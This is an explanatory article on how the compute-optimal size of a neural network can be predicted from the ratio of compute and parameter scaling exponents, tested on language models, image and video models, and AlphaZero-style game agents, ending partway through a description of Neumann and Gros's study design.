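# Predicting the Compute-Optimal Size of a Neural Network from Its Scaling Exponents

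## Network size, training compute and how playing strength is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights, or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Hardware and money usually fix the total amount of arithmetic in advance. Each example takes more arithmetic in a larger network, so a larger network trains on fewer examples. The best size is somewhere between a network too small to make use of all its training data and one so large that its training stops too early.

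Experiments show this optimum. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fixed nine compute budgets and trained language models (networks that predict the next piece of a text) of many sizes at each one, adjusting the amount of text so that every run in a group used the same total arithmetic. At each budget, the final error fell as size increased, reached a minimum, then rose. A plot of error against size at a fixed budget is called an IsoFLOP profile. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. One such model, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By the paper's fitted curve, the best use of the same budget would have been 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens.

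The best network size grows with the training compute budget, in many experiments as a power of the budget. A short formula predicts the exponent from two other measurements, without a search for the best size. Researchers do not all count or measure the quantities in the formula the same way, so using it takes some care.

### Counting parameters, data and compute

N is the parameter count, the number of trainable weights. D is the amount of training data, measured in tokens for a language model, game positions for a board-game agent, and time steps for an agent in a simulated world. C is the training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) in the training run.

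For the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, the three are tied together by simple arithmetic, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out. Running the network forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward, to find how each weight should change, takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

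C ≈ 6ND

Training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOPs, according to a table of estimates in *UberWeb* (2026).

The approximation depends on which parameters are counted in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into vectors, because the trends were cleaner without them. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also excludes embeddings but includes the final layer, which converts the network's output into token probabilities. For mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only part of the network, the *UberWeb* table counts only the active parameters. Some developers count operations directly instead of using the approximation. *Apertus* (2025) adds up the operations in its 70-billion-parameter transformer one type at a time and arrives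 at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOPs.

Convolutional networks, common in agents that take images as input, apply the same weights at many places in an image, so their compute per image is not six times the parameter count. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures size as M, the FLOPs spent on each frame the agent observes, and writes compute as C = MD. Dropping the factor of six does not affect the exponent, because compute is still proportional to size times data, and doubling the network at fixed compute still halves the data.

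### Power laws

A power law is a relation of the form

y = k·x^α

with a coefficient k and an exponent α. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k + α log x, which is the equation of a straight line. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the exponent is the slope of the line and the coefficient sets its height. Multiplying x by ten multiplies y by 10^α, wherever on the line one starts.

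The coefficient depends on units and details of the set-up. Kaplan and colleagues note that their coefficients depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, and so have no fundamental meaning. Researchers hope to carry the exponent from small experiments to large ones, but Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that an exponent describes only one family of models over the interval in which it was fitted. Real curves tend to be flat at the start and end, with a straight slope in between.

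When the scaling exponent is small, even a modest reduction in error requires a much larger network. Kaplan and colleagues found that the error of their language models fell as N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, when neither data nor compute limited them. At that rate, doubling the network cuts the error by about 5 percent. Halving the error would take 2^(1/0.076), or roughly 9,000, times as many parameters, if the same power law held that far.

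### Loss, and the part of it that no network can remove

The error is the cross-entropy loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats.

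Even a perfect model would not reach zero, since text is not fully predictable. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, split the loss accordingly:

L(x) = L_∞ + (x_0/x)^α

where x is parameter count, data or compute. The constant L_∞ is the irreducible loss. It estimates the entropy of the data, meaning the uncertainty that remains when one knows the true probabilities. The rest, the reducible loss, estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. This reading assumes that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would model the data exactly.

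Some evidence supports treating the floor as a property of the data. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues obtained a floor of 3.12 nats per token from the curve of loss against network size and 3.13 from the curve against compute. They could not obtain a meaningful estimate for language, and the language fits of 2020 do not include a floor. Only the reducible part of the loss follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a wrong value for the floor bends the line and changes any exponent taken from its slope.

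### Three exponents and how researchers measure them

The parameter exponent, α_N, describes how performance improves with size when compute and data are not limiting. To measure it, researchers train networks of many sizes, each for so long that further training makes little difference, and plot this converged performance against N. Kaplan and colleagues did so with transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained to near convergence on a collection of about 23 billion tokens. (The data exponent, α_D, is the mirror image. It comes from large networks trained on datasets of different sizes.)

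The compute exponent, α_C, is the slope of the compute-optimal frontier, which plots the best performance that a network of any size reached at each compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed budget is to train a very large model and stop well before it has finished improving, so networks on the frontier are far from converged. α_N describes networks at the end of their training, and any formula that combines the two exponents has to account for this difference.

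Last comes the optimal-size exponent, a, in

N_opt ∝ C^a

The compute-optimal network size N grows with training compute C as C^a, and a can be measured in two ways. One is to plot the size of the network at each point of the frontier against compute. The other is to fit a parabola to the IsoFLOP profile for each of several compute budgets and take the size at its lowest point. Because C is proportional to ND, where D is the amount of training data, the optimal D grows as C^(1−a). With 100 times the compute, the optimal network has 10 times the parameters and trains on 10 times the data if a = 0.5, or 25 times the parameters and 4 times the data if a = 0.7.

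### Agents that learn by playing themselves

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its weights to collect more of them. Its training data come from its own behavior rather than a fixed set of examples, and they change as that behavior improves. Zheng and colleagues give this as a reason why the scaling laws of language models might not apply to reinforcement learning.

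The best-known case for board games is DeepMind's program AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value, which estimates the final result. These outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulation at a time. The search favors moves that the network rates as likely and good and that have had few visits so far. The visit counts then determine the move.

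Training uses no human games. The program starts from random weights and plays against itself, with the search choosing the moves for both sides. Each game ends with a result of −1, 0 or +1. Training then moves the network's value toward that result and its move probabilities toward those the search produced. The search plays better than the network does alone, so imitating it improves the network, which in turn improves the search.

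Generating the games takes most of the compute. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized chips for self-play and 64 newer-generation chips to train the networks. Neumann and Gros (2022) therefore count only self-play compute in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. Their small AlphaZero agents provide the main test of the formula outside language. They define C as the number of positions generated, times the search simulations per move, times the compute for one forward pass. They fixed the number of simulations and used fully connected networks, in which the compute per pass is proportional to the number of weights, so C is again roughly proportional to ND.

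### From Elo ratings to a power law

A player's strength can be measured only against other players, so cross-entropy loss has no direct counterpart here. Neumann and Gros tested the network's predictions on positions that a perfect solver had labeled, but the loss was a poor guide to how playing performance scaled. They instead used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess.

If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the expected score of i, counting a draw as half a win, is

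E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A player rated 400 points higher should score about 0.91. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the predicted scores. The system also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C by a predictable amount. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) points out that this assumption fails completely for a game like rock-paper-scissors, where Elo ratings carry no information.

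Underneath Elo lies the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive number γ, the playing strength, such that

E_i = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

The two formulas are the same once r = 400 log10 γ, because 10^((r_j − r_i)/400) is then simply γ_j/γ_i. Now suppose that ratings, plotted against the logarithm of network size, fall on a straight line that rises c points for every tenfold increase in parameters:

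r = c·log10 N + constant

Dividing by 400 gives log10 γ = (c/400)·log10 N + another constant, and hence

γ ∝ N^(c/400)

If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count N, playing strength follows a power law in N. Its exponent, α_N, is the Elo gain per tenfold increase in parameters divided by 400. Neumann and Gros report α_N = 0.88 for Connect Four, which corresponds to a gain of 352 Elo. An agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent, both fully trained, then has 2^0.88 = 1.84 times the strength and should score 1.84/2.84, or about 65 percent. The same conversion gives α_C when applied to the compute-optimal frontier, with training compute C in place of N.

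An exponent of exactly 1 matches a toy game, described by Jones, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strength equal to the number of draws. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent statement for keeping the best of several independent attempts at a task: each tenfold increase in attempts gains exactly 400 Elo, whatever continuous distribution the scores come from. An exponent below 1 means that an agent gains less from extra resources than a player in the toy game gains from extra draws.

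Elo has no irreducible loss, but perfect play sets a ceiling on it, and the scaling line flattens as agents approach that ceiling. Agents that close to perfect play have to be left out of the fit because they would lower the fitted slope.

### The ratio formula

The prediction is

a = α_C / α_N

Kaplan and colleagues derived the rule for predicting compute-optimal size from the ratio α_C/α_N for language models, relying on the shape of the models' training curves. Neumann and Gros applied it to AlphaZero. The prediction does not depend on the scale used to measure performance. For example, measuring playing strength by γ² instead of γ would double both α_C and α_N and leave their ratio unchanged. The individual exponents for loss and playing strength are not comparable, so the difference between 0.076 for text and 0.88 for board games does not show that increasing network size helps more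 in board games.

The formula predicts the best network size from the slopes of two performance curves, replacing a direct search that can require training hundreds of models or more. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, and the experiments in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), which varied the compression of the text as well as the size of the network, used 1,308.

The saving is smaller than it first looks, because finding α_C still requires training several sizes at each budget to identify the best performance. But the best performance is easier to measure than the size that achieves it. Near the optimum, a moderate change in size hardly alters performance, so a little noise can shift the apparent best size a lot while barely changing the apparent best score. A coarse set of sizes may therefore be enough to estimate α_C but not a. However, measuring α_N requires training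 networks for much longer than is efficient.

The formula also gives only the slope of the line. Its height must be determined from at least some networks whose best size is known, and Neumann and Gros fitted that constant to their trained agents. Any error in the slope compounds beyond the fitted range. After a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent that is 0.05 too high makes the recommended network about 60 percent too large, and one that is 0.2 too high makes it more than six times the optimal size.

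## 2020: how the formula was derived for language models

The ratio formula follows in a few lines of algebra from an assumption about how loss depends on both network size and data. The simplest assumption is that loss is the sum of two power laws, one in network size and one in data. Kaplan and colleagues started from a more complicated assumption, which used training steps instead of data, and derived the same ratio.

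### The simplest case

Suppose the loss above its floor has two parts, one that shrinks as the network grows and one that shrinks as it sees more data:

L − L_∞ = A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

A and B are positive constants. When one resource is unlimited, only the term for the other remains, so α_N and α_D are the parameter and data exponents. Training compute is C = κND, where κ is about 6 for a transformer.

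A fixed budget fixes the product ND, so a network that is 1 percent larger trains on 1 percent less data. The size term then falls by α_N percent of itself and the data term rises by α_D percent of itself. At the best size these two changes cancel:

α_N · A/N^α_N = α_D · B/D^α_D

Zhao and Ren obtain this condition by setting the derivative with respect to log N to zero. They also show that the loss at fixed compute is a strictly convex function of log N, so only one point satisfies the condition, and it is the minimum.

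For the two sides to stay equal as the budget grows, D has to grow as N^(α_N/α_D). Compute then grows as N·N^(α_N/α_D), and solving for N gives

N_opt ∝ C^a, with a = α_D/(α_N + α_D)

Along this path the two terms keep the same proportion to each other, so their sum falls as fast as either one. Putting N_opt into the size term gives a loss above the floor that falls as C^(−a·α_N), and therefore

α_C = α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D)

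Dividing this by α_N leaves α_D/(α_N + α_D), which is a.

If α_N = 0.4 and α_D = 0.6, then α_C = 0.24 and a = 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. With 100 times the compute, the best network has about 16 times (100^0.6) as many parameters and trains on about 6 times (100^0.4) as much data. Its loss above the floor drops to about a third. The constants A, B and κ set the size of the first network but do not affect these multiples.

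It may seem odd that a larger data exponent means a larger network. The reciprocals make this easier to see, because

1/α_C = 1/α_N + 1/α_D

Halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/α_N) times the parameters and 2^(1/α_D) times the data. In the example, that is 5.7 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data, which together require 18 times the compute. The quantity with the smaller exponent has to grow faster and takes the larger share of any added compute.

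Equal exponents give a = 0.5, and later fits for language models come close to that. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 from a refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and these give a = 0.51. The rule for α_C is also consistent with language-model results. With both exponents set to one third, it gives 1/6, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that a curve with that exponent fits seven compute-optimal points with R² = 0.9995.

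### The condition behind the division

α_C describes frontier networks and α_N describes converged ones, so dividing the two exponents requires knowing how close a frontier network comes to its own converged performance.

Let P stand for performance, meaning playing strength or the reciprocal of the loss. Converged performance grows as N^α_N. A frontier network reaches some fraction f of it:

P_frontier = f · P_converged(N_opt)

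The left side grows as C^α_C and the right side as f times C^(a·α_N). If f is the same at every budget, the exponents must match, so α_C = a·α_N, which gives the ratio formula a = α_C/α_N.

If f drifts with compute as C^ε, then α_C = a·α_N + ε, and the ratio α_C/α_N differs from a by ε/α_N. For example, if α_N = 0.4 and f rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while compute grows ten-thousandfold, the computed exponent is too high by about 0.05. Because the drift is divided by α_N, the same drift causes a larger error when performance depends more weakly on size.

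In the simplest case, a frontier network always reaches the same fraction of its converged performance. The balance condition makes the data term α_N/α_D times the size term at every budget, so the network's loss above the floor is always 1 + α_N/α_D times its converged value. If α_N is 0.4 and α_D is 0.6, this ratio is 1.67, which corresponds to 60 percent of converged performance.

The same holds for a much wider class of learning curves, those of the form

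P = N^α_N · g(C/N^z)

Here g is one curve shared by networks of all sizes. It rises at first and levels off once compute is ample. The factor N^α_N sets the level at which a network ends up, and N^z sets how much compute it needs to get there. Write u for C/N^z. At a fixed budget N equals (C/u)^(1/z), and substituting this gives

P = C^(α_N/z) · u^(−α_N/z) · g(u)

Compute now appears only as a factor in front, so the value of u that maximizes the rest, u*, is the same for every budget. A maximum exists as long as g rises faster than u^(α_N/z) early in training. Then N_opt = (C/u*)^(1/z), so a = 1/z and α_C = α_N/z. The ratio α_C/α_N therefore again gives the correct value of a. The frontier network always stops at the same point on the shared curve, and so at the same fraction of its converged performance.

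The compute needed per training example is proportional to network size N, so z depends on how the number of examples needed grows with N. If networks of all sizes needed the same number of examples, z would be 1 and every increase in budget should go into size. If the number of examples needed grows in proportion to size, z is 2 and a is 0.5. In the simplest case, z = 1 + α_N/α_D.

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether real learning curves share one shape. They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict image pixels and chess moves, and simpler networks on a synthetic task. They then rescaled each loss curve so that its compute and its loss above the floor both equaled one at the compute-optimal stopping point. The rescaled curves for different model sizes coincided.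 When the learning rate (the size of each weight change) decayed to zero, the curves for different sizes differed less late in training than those from repeated runs of a single size.

How closely the curves match is a sensitive test of the exponent. On chess, Qiu and colleagues had estimated that data should grow as N^1.02. When they changed this to N^1.2, which lowers a from 0.50 to 0.45, the curves no longer matched, even though the final loss was only slightly worse.

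This is good evidence that the networks share a curve up to the frontier. It is weaker evidence that the fraction is constant, because the fraction also depends on how much each network would have improved after the stopping point, where the rescaled curves end. Qiu and colleagues also prove that if the loss is a sum of more than two power-law terms, the curves match exactly only in the limit of large networks. The fraction can drift in small networks, which is one of several ways later work found the condition to fail.

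### Loss as a function of size and training steps

Kaplan and colleagues counted training steps rather than data. At each step the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) processes a batch of B tokens and updates the weights once. After S steps the network has processed BS tokens, so C = 6NBS. They fitted their learning curves, leaving out a warm-up period at the start, with

L(N, S_min) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S_min)^α_S

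S_min is the number of steps after a correction for batch size. The fit gave α_S = 0.76 and α_N = 0.077, slightly above the 0.076 from the converged networks alone. The constants were N_c = 6.5 × 10^13 parameters and S_c = 2,100 steps. For a network of a billion parameters, the first term stays at 2.35 nats throughout training, while the second falls from about 0.31 nats after 10,000 corrected steps to 0.05 after 100,000. The equation has no floor term, so L is the whole loss.

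The correction is necessary because most of the runs used a single batch size, 2^19 or about 524,000 tokens, and no single batch size is efficient throughout training. Each step changes the weights based on an average over the batch, which is a noisy estimate. While the batch is small, doubling it improves the estimate and nearly halves the number of steps needed. Above a threshold called the critical batch size, the estimate is already good and the extra tokens are mostly wasted. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) showed that the amount of noise predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude, across tasks where that size ranged from 20 to more than 10 million.

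For any target loss, Kaplan and colleagues related the steps S and the tokens E = BS needed to reach it by

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps needed with enormous batches and E_min the number of tokens needed with tiny ones. The critical batch size B_crit is E_min/S_min, and training at that size takes twice the minimum of each. Measurements on transformers of two sizes suggested that it depends on the loss but not on the network:

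B_crit = B_*/L^(1/α_B), with B_* ≈ 2 × 10^8 tokens and α_B ≈ 0.21

The critical batch size, B_crit, doubles whenever the loss falls by about 13 percent. Dividing each run's compute by 1 + B/B_crit, where B is the run's batch size, gives the least compute needed to reach the same loss.

This changes the slope of the frontier as well as its height. By the fitted equation, the critical batch size is about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 nats and 1.07 million at a loss of 3. A run with 524,000-token batches therefore uses 2.9 times the minimum compute to reach a loss of 4, but 1.5 times the minimum to reach a loss of 3. The correction lowered the frontier's exponent from 0.057 to 0.050.

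### Stopping 10 percent above the converged loss

To find the best network, Kaplan and colleagues replaced the number of steps by C/(6N·B_crit) and minimized the loss at fixed compute. The batch size itself depends on the loss, but at the minimum the loss does not change with N, so that dependence drops out. What remains is a balance like the earlier one:

α_S · (S_c/S)^α_S = α_N · (N_c/N)^α_N

The step term is therefore α_N/α_S, or about 10 percent, of the size term at every compute budget. Compute-optimal training stops when the network's loss is about 10 percent above the value it would reach with unlimited training. This is the constant-fraction condition, derived here from the fitted shape of the learning curves.

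Kaplan and colleagues compared stopping 10 percent above the converged loss with stopping 2 percent above it, which they estimated was what researchers usually did. To reach the same loss, the compute-optimal run needs a network 2.7 times as large, but it makes 7.7 times fewer updates and uses 65 percent less compute.

Three quantities now share the budget: size, batch size and steps. Their reciprocals add as before:

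1/α_C = 1/α_N + 1/α_B + 1/α_S

N grows as C^(α_C/α_N), which is the ratio formula, while batch size grows as C^(α_C/α_B) and steps as C^(α_C/α_S). Batch size and steps together take the place of data in the simplest case. Their combined exponent is 1/(1/0.21 + 1/0.76), or 0.165, so the simple formula gives a = 0.165/(0.077 + 0.165) = 0.68.

The derivation does not use the data exponent that Kaplan and colleagues had measured, α_D = 0.095, which would give a = 0.56. They measured it by training a large network on small subsets of the text until the test loss stopped improving, so it describes what happens when data run out, whereas the learning-curve equation describes training in which they do not.

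### Predicted and observed exponents

Kaplan and colleagues found from the corrected learning curves that the best size grew as C^0.73. Their formula predicted an exponent of 0.71, and they described the two as matching to within a few percent. However, the 0.71 depends on a value of 0.054 for α_C, and the constants in the same paper give lower values.

| Where α_C comes from | α_C | α_N | Predicted a |
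|---|---|---|---|
| Value stated with the prediction | 0.054 | 0.076 | 0.71 |
| Computed from the fitted α_N, α_B and α_S | 0.052 | 0.077 | 0.68 |
| Fitted directly to the corrected frontier | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.66 |

Rounding does not explain the difference. Even if each fitted constant takes the most favorable value its rounding allows, α_C is at most 0.053 and the ratio is at most 0.69. The predicted exponent is therefore between 0.66 and 0.71, while the observed exponent is 0.73. These are still close, but not as close as in the published comparison, and every prediction is too low.

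A small departure from the constant-fraction condition would be enough to cause this gap. With a directly fitted α_C of 0.050, an observed exponent of 0.73 implies that frontier networks stop slightly further from convergence as budgets grow. Going from 5 percent above the converged loss to 16 percent above it, as compute grows by eight orders of magnitude, would explain the whole gap. Small errors in the fits would explain it equally well.

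The test is also not fully independent, because both exponents come from learning curves corrected with the same batch-size equation, so an error in that equation affects both. The formula's result depends heavily on this equation. If the critical batch size did not grow, the formula would give α_S/(α_N + α_S), or 0.91, instead of 0.68. Kaplan and colleagues said they were not especially confident in the equation far outside the range of losses they had measured.

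*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) later measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open language models. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. This fits the claim that network size matters little, but the leveling off is unexpected under a power law that keeps rising as the loss falls.

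Schaipp points out a more basic problem with the relation between steps and tokens. It implies that the best batch size is always one, since the smallest batch uses the fewest tokens. In practice, the best batch size for the widely used AdamW optimizer grows with the amount of data. Schaipp replaces the relation with a sum of three power laws, in size, batch size and steps, and finds that the best batch size grows as D^0.57. The reciprocals of the exponents add in this version too, so the structure of the 2020 derivation still holds even if its batch-size equation is wrong.

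### The same division for images, video and mathematics

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues fitted α_N, α_C and the optimal-size exponent separately for several other kinds of data. Their values can be used to run the same check on networks that were not part of the original fit.

| Data | α_N | α_C | α_C/α_N | Observed a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
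| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Images compressed to 16×16 codes | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Images compressed to 32×32 codes | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Images generated from captions | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Images followed by captions | 0.15 | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 0.69 |

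The observed exponents range from 0.64 to 0.75, with an average of 0.69. The computed ones range from 0.58 to 1.07 and are too high on average, at 0.85. A value above 1 makes no practical sense, because it would mean training on less data as the compute budget grows.

The ratio's errors have three likely causes. Henighan and colleagues warn that their largest networks had not fully converged, which would tend to make α_N too small and the ratio too large. They also made no correction for batch size. Finally, in several rows they fitted different floors to the two curves (0.28 and 0.14 nats for mathematics), so the two exponents describe declines toward different floors. For the three kinds of uncompressed images, the floors agree to within 0.01 nats and the ratio is more accurate, though still about 0.08 too high on average.

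So the formula did noticeably worse here than on text, and reading the best size directly gave steadier results than dividing the exponents. Exponents that look well determined to two digits can still be too imprecise to give a reliable ratio.

### Where the language-model trends had to end

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated a point beyond which their equations could not all be true. In compute-optimal training, N grows as C^0.73, so the amount of data grows only as about C^0.27. The loss attainable from a limited dataset falls as D^−0.095, or roughly C^−0.03 on that schedule. The loss predicted for compute-optimal training falls faster, as C^−0.050, so it would eventually drop below what the data allowed.

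"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" puts the crossing at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, corresponding to a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. It describes these values as uncertain by an order of magnitude in either direction. The crossing was far beyond the compute used in any of the paper's runs, but training Qwen3-8B used roughly 1.7 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is more than the central estimate.

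One conjecture in the paper is that the loss at the crossing roughly equals the entropy of text. If text has a loss floor near 1.7 nats, the 10 percent rule needs to be re-examined. A network with a converged loss of 3.0 would stop at 3.3, where its distance above the floor is 1.2 times what it would be at convergence. For a network with a converged loss of 2.0, which would stop at 2.2, the ratio is 1.7. The fraction can be constant for the whole loss or for the part above the floor, but not for both, and fits over the range of the 2020 experiments could not determine which.

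### The cost of missing the best size

How much an error in a matters depends on how much worse a network of the wrong size performs. The learning-curve equation answers this as well. If N is the size used and N_opt the best size for a given target loss, Kaplan and colleagues find that the compute needed to reach that loss rises by a factor of

(N/N_opt) · [1 + (α_S/α_N)(1 − (N_opt/N)^α_N)]^(−1/α_S)

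Training a network between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size takes at most 20 percent more compute than training one of the optimal size. At 2.2 times the optimum, the network needs 45 percent fewer steps, so it can finish training sooner with enough hardware. A smaller network takes less compute to run after training.

Outside that range, the compute needed rises much faster when the network is too small than when it is too large. A network at half the best size needs about 40 percent more compute, and one at 0.4 times the best size needs more than twice as much. Below about 0.29 times, even the network's converged loss is above the target. A network ten times too large would need only 2.8 times the compute, but Kaplan and colleagues caution against trusting the equation for very large networks, which would still be in the early part of training that it does not describe. When the exponent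 is in doubt, based on these fits, erring toward a larger network is better.

At an exponent of 0.050, a 20 percent difference in compute changes the loss by only about 0.9 percent, or 0.03 nats at a loss of 3. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. It is therefore hard to tell the best size from one twice as large from a single run at each size, and an observed exponent such as 0.73 depends on averaging over many sizes and a wide range of budgets.

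The tolerance translates directly into a requirement on a, because an error of δ in the exponent puts the size off by a factor of R^δ after an R-fold increase in compute. If the best size is known exactly at the starting budget, staying between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimum requires an exponent within these limits:

| Increase in compute | Largest underestimate of a | Largest overestimate of a |
|---|---|---|
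| 100 times | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 times | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 100,000,000 times | 0.03 | 0.04 |

By this standard, the exponent of 0.71 that Kaplan and colleagues predicted is as good as the 0.73 they observed, even across their whole range of compute. The 0.68 from the fitted constants is accurate enough for a ten-thousandfold increase in compute but not for a millionfold one. The 0.66 from the directly fitted frontier is accurate enough for a thousandfold increase. An error as large as the gap between 0.73 and the later value of about 0.5 takes the prediction outside the tolerated range after roughly a thirtyfold increase.

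Using an inaccurate exponent can add little to the loss over a moderate range of compute. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) reports a fitted exponent of 0.69 for networks trained on chemical data, but its experiments used a rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. At the smallest budget, 3 × 10^15 FLOPs, the rule gives a network of 5 million parameters, where the fitted optimum is 2.5 million. At the largest, 10^19 FLOPs, it gives about 290 million, where the optimum is 700 million. The loss stayed within 1 percent of the fitted best throughout this roughly 3,000-fold range of compute, but the mismatch in size would keep widening at larger budgets if both trends continued.

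## 2021–2022: the two exponents measured on AlphaZero agents

The 2020 exponents came from networks trained on fixed collections of text, images or video. AlphaZero agents learn from their own games instead, and applying the ratio formula to them requires α_C and α_N for playing strength. The data for α_C came first, from the board game Hex.

### Elo against compute in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 cells. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved about 2,800 snapshots during training, gave each an Elo rating based on its games, and looked at the highest rating at each amount of compute.

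This frontier rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase. Larger boards took more compute to play well, but the slope was the same for every board size. Jones could therefore use experiments on small boards to predict results on larger ones.

Neumann and Gros later interpreted Jones's line as a power law, which Jones had not done, and read a compute exponent of about 1.3 from the data. The fitted slope was 510 Elo, and dividing by 400 gives 1.28. As a check, Jones also rated agents by their games against the top agent. That slope was 600, which gives 1.5. The choice of opponents alone can therefore change the exponent by about 0.2.

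Jones also remarked that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games. That would mean an exponent of 1, as in Jones's toy game of random draws, whereas an exponent of 1.28 gives a win rate of 71 percent. The two are hard to tell apart after one doubling, but with ten times the compute, the odds of winning are 10 to 1 for an exponent of 1 and 19 to 1 for 1.28. The remark works as a rule of thumb, but the slope is better evidence because it is based on the whole frontier.

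For Hex, Jones fitted Elo against compute but did not report how the strength of fully trained agents grows with network size, which the formula also needs.

### Early size exponents

*Investment vs. reward in a competitive knapsack problem* (Neumann and Gros, 2021) had already compared networks of different sizes on a much simpler game. Two players take turns picking from 16 items, each with a weight and a value. Both have the same weight limit, and the player with the higher total value wins. Elo rose by 400 for every tenfold increase in the number of hidden neurons, so a network with three times as many neurons as its opponent won three games out of four.

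That is an exponent of 1 in neurons, not parameters. In a wide fully connected network, most parameters are connections between hidden layers, and their number grows as the square of the width, so the same result would mean a parameter exponent closer to 0.5.

Neumann and Gros, in *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2022), counted parameters directly and used three real games: Connect Four; Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quadrant of the board after each placement; and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. They trained four networks of each size for 2,000 optimization steps and found size exponents of 0.35 for Connect Four, 0.45 for Oware and 0.65 for Pentago. Deeper Connect Four networks, trained for 4,000 steps, gave an exponent of 0.43.

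They had chosen the number of steps so that even the largest networks would converge. But their main study, from the same year, used 10,000 steps and found exponents of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. For Connect Four they had also changed how long agents play varied moves at the start of each training game, so longer training may not explain the whole increase. They didn't change that setting for Pentago, so its rise from 0.65 to 0.87 is stronger evidence that training length matters.

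Errors this large would ruin a prediction. Dividing the main study's compute exponent, 0.55, by the early size exponents gives a = 1.6 for Connect Four and 0.85 for Pentago. The Connect Four value makes no practical sense because it is above 1.

### The design of the main study

Neumann and Gros chose Connect Four and Pentago because they are hard enough to require learning but take little enough compute to train many agents. A Connect Four player has at most 7 legal moves per turn and the average game lasts 25 moves, while a Pentago player can have up to 288 legal moves and the average game lasts 17.

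The networks were fully connected. Two hidden layers processed the board, followed by one hidden layer for the move probabilities and another for the value. All hidden layers in a network had the same width, which ranged from 4 to 256 neurons across networks. For Connect Four, which has 126 inputs, these widths give roughly 600 to 230,000 parameters.

Neumann and Gros varied only the width of their networks. They justified keeping the depth fixed by citing Kaplan and colleagues, who found that a transformer's exact shape hardly matters once it has at least two layers. That finding concerns language models, so applying it to small game-playing networks is an assumption.

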